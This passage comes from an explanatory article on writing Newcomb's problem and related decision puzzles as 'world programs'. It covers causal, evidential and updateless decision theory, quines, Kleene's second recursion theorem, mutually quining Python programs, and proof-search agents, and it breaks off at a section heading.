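# World programs and mutual quining: modelling a predictor that simulates an agent

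## Newcomb's problem and why one would write it as a program

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among possible acts. A person faces a choice that a reliable predictor has already forecast. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of argument have produced no consensus. Since about 2010, contributors to the discussion site LessWrong and a few researchers close to them have studied the problem by writing it as a short computer program, a "world program", in which the person and the predictor are both pieces of code.

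### The puzzle and its two arguments

An agent faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing, action 1 in the code below) or both boxes (two-boxing, action 2). Earlier, a predictor, often called Omega, forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this and that the predictor is usually right, but does not know which forecast it made.

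| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box (1) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes (2) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both is that the boxes are already filled. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines that the opaque box has no back, so that a friend behind it can see what is inside, though she cannot signal. Whatever she sees, she knows that the agent will leave with $1,000 more by taking both. In the table, the lower row beats the upper one by that amount in each column, a relation that decision theorists call dominance.

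The argument for taking one box is that one-boxers leave richer. In Yudkowsky's version, the agent has watched a thousand earlier games in which the forecast was always right, so every two-boxer went home with $1,000 and every one-boxer with a million. The argument also holds for a much less accurate predictor. If the forecast is right with probability R, whichever choice a person makes, one-boxers average R × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. Neal calculates that at R = 0.9 this is $900,000 against $101,000. One-boxers average more for any R above 0.5005.

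Two-boxers accept the arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they usually reply that the problem is an odd case in which irrational people get the reward.

### Three decision theories

The general theory behind two-boxing is causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The contents of the opaque box are held fixed because the agent's choice does not cause them. If p is the agent's probability that the box contains the million, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so a CDT agent takes both boxes whatever the value of p.

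Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, judged by conditional probability. Learning that one had taken a single box would be good news about its contents, so an EDT agent one-boxes whenever R exceeds 0.5005.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the difference between EDT and CDT using A for the act and U for the payoff. An EDT agent picks the act a that maximises E(U | A = a), the average payoff among those who in fact do a. A CDT agent picks the act a that maximises E(U(a)), the average payoff if some outside intervention set everyone's act to a.

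Updateless decision theory (UDT) originated in Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A UDT agent chooses the output of its decision algorithm and judges each possible output by all its consequences, including those that come through other programs running the same algorithm. In a later version, which abramdemski and JoshuaFox describe in *Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, and ranks policies using the beliefs it held before observing anything. If the predictor runs the agent's algorithm, the output "one box" determines both the prediction and the agent's action, so the UDT agent one-boxes.

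Dai's post also contains the idea that leads to world programs, which is to treat the physical universe as a program that calls the agent's algorithm as a subroutine, and then ask which return value leads to the best outcome.

### What the wording leaves open

Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how the predictor makes its prediction. Neal attributes much of the continuing disagreement about the problem to this omission and compares two mechanisms. One is to sort people into categories and predict that each person will do what most people in their category have done before. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in church, diet and reading, and perhaps also in their first instincts about the boxes. Someone with the parish rolls or library records could conceivably reach 80% accuracy without understanding why the predictions work. The other mechanism is to scan a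 person's brain and simulate their deliberation. Near-perfect accuracy would seem to require this, because a choice can depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil lead breaks halfway through a calculation.

Neal recommends taking both boxes against the sorter but only the opaque box against the simulator. The argument for taking one box is causal. Neal assumes that a faithful simulation would be conscious, so the person deliberating cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation. If they are the simulation, their choice determines whether the predictor fills the opaque box. Many philosophers would reject one or the other recommendation. But if Neal is roughly right that the mechanism matters, two people who picture different predictors can disagree because they are answering different questions.

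A careless choice of mechanism can even remove the puzzle. Neal discusses a published vignette in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. But she knows how philosophy students choose, so she could have worked out beforehand that the box was empty, which would have left her nothing to puzzle over.

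Authors also differ on whether the predictor can err. Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and presumed that at 60% accuracy everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts this, and other writers have used accuracies of 90% or 95%. Nozick also stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will choose at random. Without such a rule, it is unclear what "reliable" means. Suppose half the population one-boxes with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the halves apart will be right 80% of the time, yet a member of the first half who knows their own plan can infer that the million is in the box, whichever choice they end up making.

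The usual wording also leaves open whether the forecast would have been different had the agent reasoned differently. Sjölander asks which theory would earn more if a policymaker could make a whole population adopt it. For a predictor accurate enough that EDT agents one-box, the answer depends on how much more likely a two-boxing forecast becomes when people follow CDT instead of EDT. With the payoffs above, EDT earns more if that difference exceeds 0.001 (the $1,000 divided by the $1,000,000), and CDT earns more if it is smaller. If the predictor looks only at age and schooling, changing the theory would not affect its forecasts, so the difference would be zero. If it detects traces of the reasoning itself, the difference would easily exceed 0.001.

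The deepest gap in the theories above is that they don't define which actions a deterministic agent could have taken. A predictor can succeed because the agent's behaviour follows from its make-up, and in the limiting case the agent is deterministic, so there is exactly one thing it will do. Yet, as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out, every theory above compares several acts, all but one of which never happen. For EDT, the problem is that given a full enough description of a deterministic agent, any act it will not take has probability zero, and a probability conditional on a zero-probability event is undefined. CDT needs a rule for constructing the imaginary situation in which a deterministic part of the world does something it does not do. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) attributes the whole dispute to the definition of free choice: two-boxing follows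 from a stronger definition and one-boxing from a weaker one, and the apparent paradox comes from switching between them.

### The problem in four lines

Code forces an answer to each of these questions, because a program with a hole in it does not run. The shortest version comes from Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. Lightly rewritten in Python, it is this:

```
def world():
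    opaque = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    clear = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + clear
```

The function agent() takes no input and returns 1 or 2. The first call models the predictor, and its result determines what goes in the opaque box. The second call is the agent's choice and determines whether the $1,000 is added to the total. If agent() returns 1, the opaque box gets $1,000,000, the clear box adds nothing, and world() returns 1,000,000. If agent() returns 2, the opaque box gets nothing and world() returns 1,000. The table's other two outcomes, $0 and $1,001,000, cannot occur, because the same deterministic function would have to return different numbers on the first and second lines.

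The predictor works by running the agent, so it cannot err. Modelling a fallible predictor requires writing a specific kind of fault into the first line. Since agent() is also code with a single return value, "could have chosen otherwise" has to refer to something in how agent() arrives at that value. Slepnev gives agent() access to the source code of both functions (how a program can contain its own source is a separate matter) and has it search for proofs of sentences such as "if agent() returns 1, then world() returns 1,000,000". When the search ends, agent() returns the action with the largest payoff found. The alternatives the agent "considers" are sentences in that search, which can run to completion even though only one of them describes what happens.

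The four-line program models only a predictor that simulates the agent, not one that predicts from parish records. A two-boxer who pictures the predictor as a shrewd judge of character could therefore accept everything that follows from the program without changing their mind about the original problem.

### Proof, and conditionals with false premises

Slepnev's agent works by finding proofs, so it needs an exact definition of a proof, which a formal system supplies. A formal system consists of a fixed set of axioms, which are sentences accepted without proof, and a fixed set of rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each is either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier sentences. A machine can check such a list. The usual system in this literature is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover the whole numbers, addition,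 multiplication and the principle of induction. PA can also be used to reason about the boxes in Newcomb's problem, because one can encode programs as numbers, and "agent() returns 1" then becomes a statement of arithmetic.

Machine-checked proof is now an everyday tool. The proof assistant Lean, introduced in the MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), checks every proof with a small trusted core, so it doesn't matter whether the source of a proof is trustworthy. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes a workshop where mathematicians spent five eight-hour days using Lean to prove the remaining subgoals in a formal proof of the prime number theorem. Slepnev's agent uses the same kind of checking, but it finds proofs by blind search instead of relying on mathematicians.

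Two properties of formal systems matter for such an agent. A system is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Every sound system is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system may still prove falsehoods. By the ordinary rules of logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, so an inconsistent system proves that world() returns 1,000, that it returns a billion, and that 0 = 1.

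Logicians use the word "if" in a way that strikes most newcomers as wrong. In a formal system, "if P then Q" is false when P is true and Q is false, and true in every other case. It is therefore true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. The reason is that general claims have to hold in every instance. For example, it is plainly true that for every whole number n, if n is greater than 10, then n is greater than 5. For n = 3, this becomes "if 3 is greater than 10, then 3 is greater than 5", and both halves are false. For n = 7, the first half is false and the second is true. The conditional has to count as true in both cases, or the general claim would fail.

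Suppose that agent() returns 1. The sentence "if agent() returns 2, then world() returns 1,000" is then true, but so are the versions with 7 and with a billion, because all three have the same false premise. An agent that compared its options by checking which conditionals are true would get no guidance about the action it is not going to take. Provability distinguishes between them better. The sentence with 1,000 has a short proof that uses only the four lines of world() and none of the code of agent(). The sentence with 7 is provable only if the system can also prove that agent() does not return 2, because together with the sentence with 1,000 it implies that returning 2 would make world() equal to both numbers.

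## How two programs can each contain the other's source code

The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* searches for proofs about the source code of agent() and world(), so it needs the text of a program that contains the agent itself. Storing that text word for word in the agent's file would not work. If a predictor's file contains the agent's whole file and some instructions of its own, it is longer than the agent's file, so the agent's file cannot also contain the predictor's. For the same reason, no program can contain a word-for-word copy of its entire text along with instructions for using it.

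Engineers meet a version of this problem in practice. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) considers two servers, A and B, that exchange confidential data. Before sending anything, each must check that the other is running the right program by comparing a fingerprint of the other's code (a short string computed from the text) with an expected value. If a programmer pastes B's fingerprint into A's code, A's fingerprint changes. Pasting A's new fingerprint into B's code then changes B's fingerprint, so the programmer has to update A again, and so on forever.

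Imamura points out that this regress arises only when the references form a loop. If the agent's code doesn't refer to the predictor, a programmer can write the agent first and paste a copy into the predictor. The programmer needs a special technique only when the agent also reasons about the predictor's code.

### Quines

The way out is for a program to hold a description from which it can rebuild the text, instead of the text itself. The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own source code without reading it from anywhere. Douglas Hofstadter coined the name in honour of the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. This is a quine in Python:

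```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template in which %r marks a gap that Python fills with a piece of text in quotation marks, \n stands for a line break, and %% stands for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result. The output is "s = ", the template in quotation marks, a line break, and "print(s % s)", which together match the program's two lines exactly.

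The length argument fails here because the program stores a template with a gap in it rather than its whole text. It makes the second copy of the template only when it runs.

Instead of printing the rebuilt text, the program could count its characters, search for proofs about it, or pass it to another function. Programmers regard opening the source file on disk as cheating. The better reason to rule it out for a world program is that the file would be an outside input, and a world program has none.

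Quines can be written without Python's tools for handling text. In *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, Moss builds one in a language with only two symbols, 1 and #, and five kinds of instruction. Moss first writes a program that turns any text x into instructions for writing x. A second program, diag, turns x into those instructions followed by x. Applying diag to its own text yields a program in two parts. The first writes the text of diag into memory, and the second is diag, which then runs on that text and produces both parts.

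### Kleene's second recursion theorem

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a general theorem that covers all such programs. For any computable procedure that takes the text of a program as one of its inputs, there is a program that behaves exactly as the procedure would if given that program's own text.

To put this in symbols, write e(z) for the result of running the program with text e on the input z. For every computable F(e, z) there is a text e such that, for every z,

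```
e(z) = F(e, z)
```

The equation also covers computations that never finish, so if F(e, z) runs forever, e also runs forever on the input z. If F returns its first input, the program e is a quine. If F returns the length of its first input, e returns its own length.

According to *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010), Kleene stated and proved the second recursion theorem in the last two lines of one section of a short paper. The proof uses a procedure S that fixes the first input of a program. Given a program text p and a value y, S(p, y) is the text of a program that takes z and runs p on y and z. In most programming languages, S could produce this text by adding a line at the top of p that sets the first input to y.

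Now let d be the text of a program that takes two inputs, t and z, and computes F(S(t, t), z). Define e as S(d, d). Then

```
e(z) = d(d, z) = F(S(d, d), z) = F(e, z)
```

The first step uses the definition of S, the second the definition of d, and the third the definition of e. In the Python quine, the template corresponds to d, and filling the template with itself corresponds to forming S(d, d). The proof is short but not obvious. Moschovakis reports that when students asked Kleene how he had found it, he replied, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around" with the property of S.

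### The theorem for two programs

A predictor and an agent that refer to each other call for a theorem with two unknown texts. For any computable F and G, there are texts a and b such that, for every z,

```
a(z) = F(a, b, z)
b(z) = G(a, b, z)
```

Moss calls this Smullyan's Double Recursion Theorem, after the logician Raymond Smullyan, who used it in work connected with Gödel's incompleteness theorems. If a is the predictor and b is the agent, F describes what the predictor should do when given both texts, and G does the same for the agent. A puzzle designer can write F and G as if the two texts were ordinary variables, and the theorem gives programs that don't need them as inputs.

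The proof applies Kleene's theorem twice, and the first application needs a version with a parameter. Suppose F takes a third input y. For each value of y there is a program that satisfies Kleene's equation with that y held fixed. Call its text n(y), so that

```
n(y)(z) = F(n(y), y, z)
```

The proof above still works with y as an extra input. Let d be a program that computes F(S(t, t, y), y, z) from the inputs t, y and z, where S now fixes two inputs instead of one, and define n(y) as S(d, d, y). This also gives a method for computing n(y) from y. Weber's *The Recursion Theorem* proves a closely related version in which n is also a total function, meaning that it returns a text for every y, even when the program with that text never finishes.

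The derivation for two programs then goes as follows.

1. For each y, find n(y) such that n(y)(z) = F(n(y), y, z). If y is a guess at the agent's text, n(y) is a predictor that has its own text and treats y as the agent's.
2. Since n is computable, so is the function that takes e and z to G(n(e), e, z). By Kleene's theorem there is a text b such that b(z) = G(n(b), b, z).
3. Define a as n(b). Setting y = b in step 1 gives a(z) = F(a, b, z), and step 2 becomes b(z) = G(a, b, z).

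The agent b obtains its own text the way a quine does, then applies n to it to produce the predictor's text, so b doesn't store the predictor's text.

### A predictor and an agent in Python

Imamura gives a different proof that works for any number of programs. It treats the whole family as one program with an extra input that selects a member, applies Kleene's theorem once, and then fixes the selector. The same idea leads to a compact pair in Python. The first file is the predictor:

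```
P = 'print(source(A))'
A = 'print(source(P))'
T = 'P = %r\nA = %r\nT = %r\ndef source(x): return T %% (P, A, T, x)\n%s'
def source(x): return T % (P, A, T, x)
print(source(A))
```

The second is the agent:

```
P = 'print(source(A))'
A = 'print(source(P))'
T = 'P = %r\nA = %r\nT = %r\ndef source(x): return T %% (P, A, T, x)\n%s'
def source(x): return T % (P, A, T, x)
print(source(P))
```

P holds the predictor's instructions and A holds the agent's. T is a template for a complete file, with a final gap, %s, for the instructions that the file will carry out. source(x) fills in the template and returns the file that ends with x. When run, each program prints the other's file exactly. Each can also obtain its own text, since source(P) is the predictor's file and source(A) is the agent's.

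These two programs only print. To model Newcomb's problem, P would instead contain instructions that examine source(A) and decide whether to fill the opaque box, and A would contain instructions that examine source(P) and return 1 or 2.

Both files contain the agent's instructions A, so editing or replacing A changes the predictor's file too, even if the predictor's own instructions P stay the same. This is a practical problem for Imamura's servers, because with the current software, updating one program means regenerating and redeploying all of them. Imamura also describes a method that would regenerate only the programs that depend on the change.

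Imamura wrote a tool, PyReflect, that generates such families automatically, and used it to build two Python servers that each compute the other's expected fingerprint from the rebuilt source. In a second test, the fingerprints came from compiled system images instead of source text. Each machine had to rebuild the other's image before computing its fingerprint, which took about 100 times as long as fingerprinting the source alone. Rebuilding a program's source therefore takes little computation, but using that source afterwards may take much more.

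### Names, arguments and quining

The predictor in the four-line world() from Slepnev's post needs none of this, because world() calls agent() by name twice. Both calls run the same definition, so the predictor's copy of the agent cannot differ from the original.

An agent that searches for proofs about agent() needs the function's source code, which it can't get by calling the function by name. The agent also can't discover its own choice by calling agent(), because that call would make another identical call, and so on without end.

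Another option is to pass the text in as an argument. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein define a version of UDT that takes a description of the environment and a description of the agent, then searches for proofs about what follows if the agent takes each action. (Counterpossible reasoning is reasoning about what would follow if something logically impossible were true.) Passing the descriptions as arguments lets a single procedure handle many different problems.

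The drawback is that the procedure depends on the description it receives. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, the actions are High, Med and Low, and the procedure receives a description of an agent hard-wired to choose Low. If it considers Med before High, it wrongly identifies Med as the best action available. They show that the procedure does find the best provably attainable outcome when the agent described runs this same procedure on these same two descriptions. Such an agent's definition has to include a description of the agent itself, and they cite Kleene's second recursion theorem to show that it exists. Passing text as an argument therefore doesn't remove the need for quining, because a program that makes the call must first obtain its own source if it is part of the text being passed.

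With quining, the program contains the text, so no caller has to supply it. Slepnev told a reader on LessWrong that he usually describes agents as functions without arguments that have the world's source code by quining. He wrote that he does this only to keep the proofs uncluttered, and that the results are the same either way. Kleene's theorem supports this, because in the equation e(z) = F(e, z) the procedure on the right receives the text as an argument, the program on the left obtains it by quining, and the two return the same value. This equivalence assumes that the argument is the program's true text. It also doesn't cover running time or proof length, so an agent with a tight limit on its proof search could conceivably succeed with one arrangement and fail with the other.

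Authors sometimes combine the two methods. *AI cooperation in practice*, which Slepnev wrote as Cousin it, describes two programs that must each cooperate or defect. Each obtains its own source by quining and receives the other's as input. This combination suits a contest in which the programmers don't know in advance which opponents their programs will face. Mutual quining is better suited to a fixed puzzle, where the author writes both programs together.

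### Where the phrase "mutually quined" appears

Slepnev used the words "mutually quined" in a March 2012 post, but not about a predictor and an agent. The post, *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012), considers an agent A that receives a proof P as input. If P is a valid proof that some action is best, A takes that action. In the first version of the code, P has to prove something about A(P), the agent's output when given P. The length problem comes up again here, because no proof is long enough to contain statements that quote all of it.

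The post's solution resembles the one for quines. It replaces the proof with a function Q that generates it, so the proof can refer to A(Q()) and needs to mention only the short program Q. The post then defines X, a sentence about A(Q()) and the payoff, and Q, a program that searches all possible proofs for a proof of X. Slepnev notes that the definitions of X and Q are mutually quined. X mentions Q, whose code must in turn specify X.

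The pair thus consists of a sentence and a program. Sentences of arithmetic can refer to themselves through a result called the diagonal lemma, which plays the part for sentences that Kleene's theorem plays for programs. In this case quining the program would be enough. If Q can obtain the text of the file that defines it along with A and the world program, it can write out X and begin its search. (The pair leads the agent to take a payoff of 5 when 10 was available.)

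### Having the code without knowing the output

None of these constructions gives a program the other program's output, or even its own. Kleene's theorem provides a program text that satisfies an equation, but the equation may constrain the output very little. An online textbook chapter, also titled *The Recursion Theorem*, gives the example of a function whose value at x is defined as its value at x + 1. Every constant function satisfies this definition, but the program that the theorem supplies tries to compute the value at x + 1, then at x + 2, and so on, and never returns. The same can happen with a predictor and an agent. If each is defined to return whatever the other returns, their definitions are consistent with both returning 1 or both returning 2, but if each runs the other to get its output, neither finishes.

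Even a program of a few lines can be hard to predict. The same chapter discusses the Collatz procedure, which starts from a whole number. If the number is even, the procedure halves it; otherwise, it triples it and adds one. It repeats this until it reaches 1. Kleene's theorem shows that a program can carry out this definition. Mathematicians have spent decades on the Collatz conjecture, which says that the program stops for every starting number.

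For some questions about a program's output, no general method can find the answer from the code. Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, proves this using a program that has access to its own text. In terms of Newcomb's problem, the proof starts from the assumption that a program H can take the text of any agent, always finishes, and correctly reports whether that agent returns 1. One can then write an agent that obtains its own text, runs H on it, and returns 2 if H reports that the agent will return 1, and returns 1 otherwise. H is wrong about this agent, so no such H exists. A predictor may still be right about every agent it actually meets.

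## The world program: an agent inside a computation with no inputs

Most models of decision-making give the world an input for the agent's choices. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to the problems of agents that are part of the world they act on, illustrates this with a video game player called Alexei. The game is a function that takes a sequence of button presses and returns a sequence of pixels. To find out what would happen if Alexei pressed a different button, anyone can run the function on a different sequence. A world program has no input for the agent's choices, because the agent is part of the code.

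### Dai's agent S and programs P

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes an agent by its source code, S (unrelated to the S in Kleene's proof). The agent receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. Dai asks what follows if S returns Y on input X instead of some other string Z.

If S returns Y on input X, any program that calls S with X receives Y. Someone who knows the rest of that program can trace what it does with Y and what it would do with another output, Z. Dai calls these differences the computational consequences of Y. A choice also has logical consequences, which extend to programs that never call S. Suppose a program calls S′, a differently written routine that always returns the same output as S. Choosing Y then also determines what S′ returns. The link might be only partial, as when S′ returns just the first bit of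 S's output or matches S on only some inputs.

The agent's preferences are about how certain programs run. Dai gives S a list of programs P1, P2, P3 and so on, each of which might be the universe. A utility function U assigns a number to every combination of execution histories E1, E2, E3 and so on, where an execution history is the full record of one program's run. For each candidate Y, the agent forms a probability distribution P_Y over these combinations. It then returns the Y that makes this sum largest:

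```
sum of P_Y(E1, E2, E3, ...) × U(E1, E2, E3, ...)
```

A deterministic program has only one execution history, so the probabilities reflect the agent's inability to work out every run in advance. Dai leaves the estimates to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine and lists its design as an open problem. A second open problem is how to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs.

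### Counterfactual mugging in code

Dai's first example is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent learns that the coin has landed heads and has to decide whether to pay. Lightly tidied, Dai's program is:

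```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads":
        if S("heads") == "give $100":
            balance -= 100
    if coin == "tails":
        if Omega_Predict(S, "heads") == "give $100":
            balance += 10000
```

P has a parameter, but the agent's preferences are about two specific runs, P("heads") and P("tails"), which have no remaining inputs. Each run's utility is its final balance, and each run has a weight of 0.5. The heads run calls S directly, while the tails run passes S to a function called Omega_Predict. Dai omits this function's code, which the agent would have to inspect to judge the function's accuracy.

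If Omega_Predict is always right, an agent that pays ends with $0 in the heads run and $10,100 in the tails run, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends with $100 in both. Paying can be worthwhile even if the predictor is much less accurate. It costs $100 in the heads run, so it only has to raise the probability of a "give $100" forecast, which yields $10,000 in the tails run, by more than 0.01.

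An agent that updated its beliefs on hearing "heads" would give the tails run a probability of zero, compare $0 with $100, and refuse. Dai's agent doesn't update this way. It can ignore a program that never calls S with the current input and doesn't depend on S's output in any other way, because its choice makes no difference there. But it has to consider P("tails"), because the result of Omega_Predict depends on what S returns for "heads".

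### Why an output can be a policy

The payoff in the tails run depends on how the agent would respond to an observation it doesn't make in that run. Evaluating an agent in this puzzle therefore requires looking at its whole policy.

Dai's 2009 agent still chose its policy one entry at a time, picking a Y only for the X it received. According to abramdemski and JoshuaFox, Dai later noticed that this version, now called UDT 1.0, sometimes fails to coordinate. Suppose that two copies of an agent receive the inputs "1" and "2". Each must answer A or B, and they earn money only if their answers differ. On input "1", neither answer is better until the agent's answer on input "2" is fixed. If the agent breaks ties alphabetically, both copies answer A and earn nothing. The revised version, UDT 1.1, compares all four possible policies and finds that the two with different answers are best. It selects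 one of these by a fixed rule and then looks up the entry for the input it received. Both copies select the same policy, so their answers differ.

An agent that returns a whole policy needs no input. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor on whose ideas Slepnev's model of Newcomb's problem builds, describes this as "unconditionally making a single conditional choice" in the discussion under *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010). With a perfect predictor, one can rewrite counterfactual mugging in this form:

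```
def world():
    policy = agent()
    heads = 0 if policy["heads"] == "give" else 100
    tails = 10100 if policy["heads"] == "give" else 100
    return 0.5 * heads + 0.5 * tails
```

The program itself supplies the coin and the observation. It returns 5,050 if the agent's policy is to give on heads, and 100 otherwise.

An agent that chooses its policy in advance can still use evidence. In another of Dai's examples, the program draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, S receives the history of earlier draws and states a probability that the next ball is red, which the program scores logarithmically. The agent wants the best average score over all possible orders of the balls, and it achieves this by stating the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. In Dai's sample run, S states 1/2, then 4/9 after a red ball,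 then 3/8 after another. An ordinary updating agent would give the same probabilities, but S reaches them by comparing policies.

### A program whose output is a constant

Slepnev's four-line program for Newcomb's problem uses no coin or observations. It returns the payoff directly, so it needs no separate utility function to evaluate its run. In the email from which the post grew, Slepnev called the program utility() instead of world(). The function world() takes no arguments, so whoever runs it supplies no input. Its two calls to agent(), one for the prediction and one for the choice, also take no arguments, so both results depend only on the agent's code.

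world() has no inputs, although the two places where agent() appears can look like inputs. Nesov argues that one can paste the agent's code into both places, after which no part of world() could count as a control variable. The result is a constant program, whose output is fixed just as the thousandth digit of pi is, whether or not anyone has worked it out.

Trying to make such a number large makes sense in two ways. The first is from the position of the programmer, who can see where the agent's code begins and ends. Slepnev points out in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* that a programmer can write several versions of agent() and compare what world() returns with each. Each version completes a different world program, so strictly speaking the programmer is selecting the program with the largest output rather than changing a constant.

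The agent can't swap itself for another program, so Nesov's account starts from what the agent knows. It has the full code of world(), but before deciding it normally can't work out what world() returns or whether the sentence "agent() returns 1" is true. It can make that sentence true by returning 1. Because the sentence implies that world() returns 1,000,000, the agent then settles both facts about arithmetic. If world() consisted only of the line "return 7", no sentence about the agent's action would help determine the output, and the agent would have no control over it.

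An agent has this kind of control, and a decision to make, only because it can't work out all the consequences of its axioms at once. One commenter on Slepnev's post observed that an agent which proves "if agent() returns 1, then world() returns 1,000,000" and then returns 1 has shown that the million was a consequence of the axioms from the start.

### Three versions of one problem

In world(), a reader can find everything that depends on the agent by looking for its name. Nesov's second version changes the first of the two calls and so removes that convenience:

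```
def world2():
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    clear = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + clear
```

The predictor is now agent2(), a separate program that is known to return the same number as agent() but may otherwise be different. It might be agent() translated into another programming language, or a program that reaches the same answer in fewer steps. In Dai's terms, the agent's effect on the clear box is a computational consequence of its output, and its effect on the opaque box is a logical one. The payoffs are still 1,000,000 if agent() returns 1 and 1,000 if it returns 2.

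The third version passes the agent's choice in as an argument:

```
def world3(action):
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    clear = 1000 if action == 2 else 0
    return opaque + clear
```

Whatever agent() returns becomes the value of action, and the prediction still comes from agent2(). This looks like Alexei's video game, and the obvious way to solve it is to try each value of action and compare the results. If agent2() returns 1, then world3(1) is 1,000,000 and world3(2) is 1,001,000. If agent2() returns 2, the results are 0 and 1,000. Action 2 is better by 1,000 in both cases, so an agent that reasons this way returns 2. But agent2() returns the same number as agent(), so it also returns 2, and the agent gets $1,000.

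Each value in that calculation is correct, since world3(2) really is 1,001,000 when agent2() returns 1. The trouble is that action always comes from agent(), so this combination never arises in the problem. Nesov makes this visible by filling in the argument:

```
def world3_closed():
    return world3(agent())
```

Substituting the body of world3() turns this into world2(). An agent would face the same problem with either program, although the header of world3() lists the action as the only thing that can vary. Nesov calls the mistake of relying on that header "explicit dependence bias". The recommended fix is to substitute all the parameters, ignore where they were substituted, and work out every dependence afresh.

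Defenders of causal decision theory needn't accept that world3() is misleading. On their view, its header shows the one dependence that matters, because the act causes the change in the clear box and doesn't cause the forecast. Nesov's comparison doesn't refute them. It does show that the choice of what to make an argument already favours one answer, even though the completed program returns the same number whichever way the author writes it. (An agent can also introduce the split itself, by treating its own call as a free variable and the rest of the program as fixed.)

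### Inferring the dependence

Nesov concludes that a problem statement should define the agent and the world but leave out how one depends on the other. The agent has to reconstruct that dependence, which Slepnev's agent does by searching for proofs.

Nesov calls the result ambient control, because an agent can affect the outcome from any place in the program where something follows from its decision, even if the code never mentions the agent. In the comments on Slepnev's post, Nesov describes a world program that uses agent1() for the prediction and agent2() for the act, while the agent knows its own code as agent3(). If the agent can prove that all three return the same number, it can reason about this program exactly as it would about world(). The program never calls agent3(), so searching for such calls would not reveal the agent's influence over the payoff.

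This approach also removes the need to specify what would happen in situations that don't occur. Whoever poses a problem writes one program that computes the actual payoff, and the agent works out what would happen in the other situations.

### Relabelled actions and altered copies

An agent that only has to solve Newcomb's problem needs none of this machinery. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which Slepnev posted in December 2011, noted that such an agent could always return 1, and asked what the proofs were for. Slepnev answered that the agent in the post works correctly for many different world programs.

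The easiest test is to swap the labels. If 1 means taking both boxes and 2 means taking only the opaque one, the program that always returns 1 gets $1,000. A good agent should return 1 in the original world and 2 in the relabelled one. It has no input identifying which world it is in, but it can obtain the text of the world program by quining. The agent applies the same procedure to that text in both cases.

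A harder test alters the agent's copies, as world2() does, or rewrites the whole world program so that nothing marks where the agent's code begins. Slepnev's agent can draw the same conclusions about a rewritten program U′ as about the original U if its formal system proves that the two are equivalent.

Soares and Fallenstein compare proof search with a method that represents the problem as a graph, with one node for the agent's algorithm and arrows to everything that depends on it. Whoever draws the graph must first find every copy of the algorithm, and they ask how anyone would recognise a copy written in a different programming language or deliberately obfuscated. Finding exact copies would still not be enough, because in one of their examples the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, so the graph must also include a source of randomness. Proof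 search doesn't need a separate step for locating the agent, because a proof that a certain output leads to a certain payoff already accounts for every place where that output matters.

However, the agent won't recognise every copy. No method can always determine whether an arbitrary program returns 1, because it could also be used to determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing's 1936 work rules out. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post also pointed out that an agent with limited time and other resources may be able to prove something about one program but not about another with the same output. The agent might therefore solve a problem when it is written as one world program but fail when the same problem is written as another.

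No agent can do well in every world program, either. Slepnev acknowledged in the same discussion that whoever writes world() could have it inspect the agent's source code and penalise that particular agent, whatever it returned.

### What it means to maximise a constant

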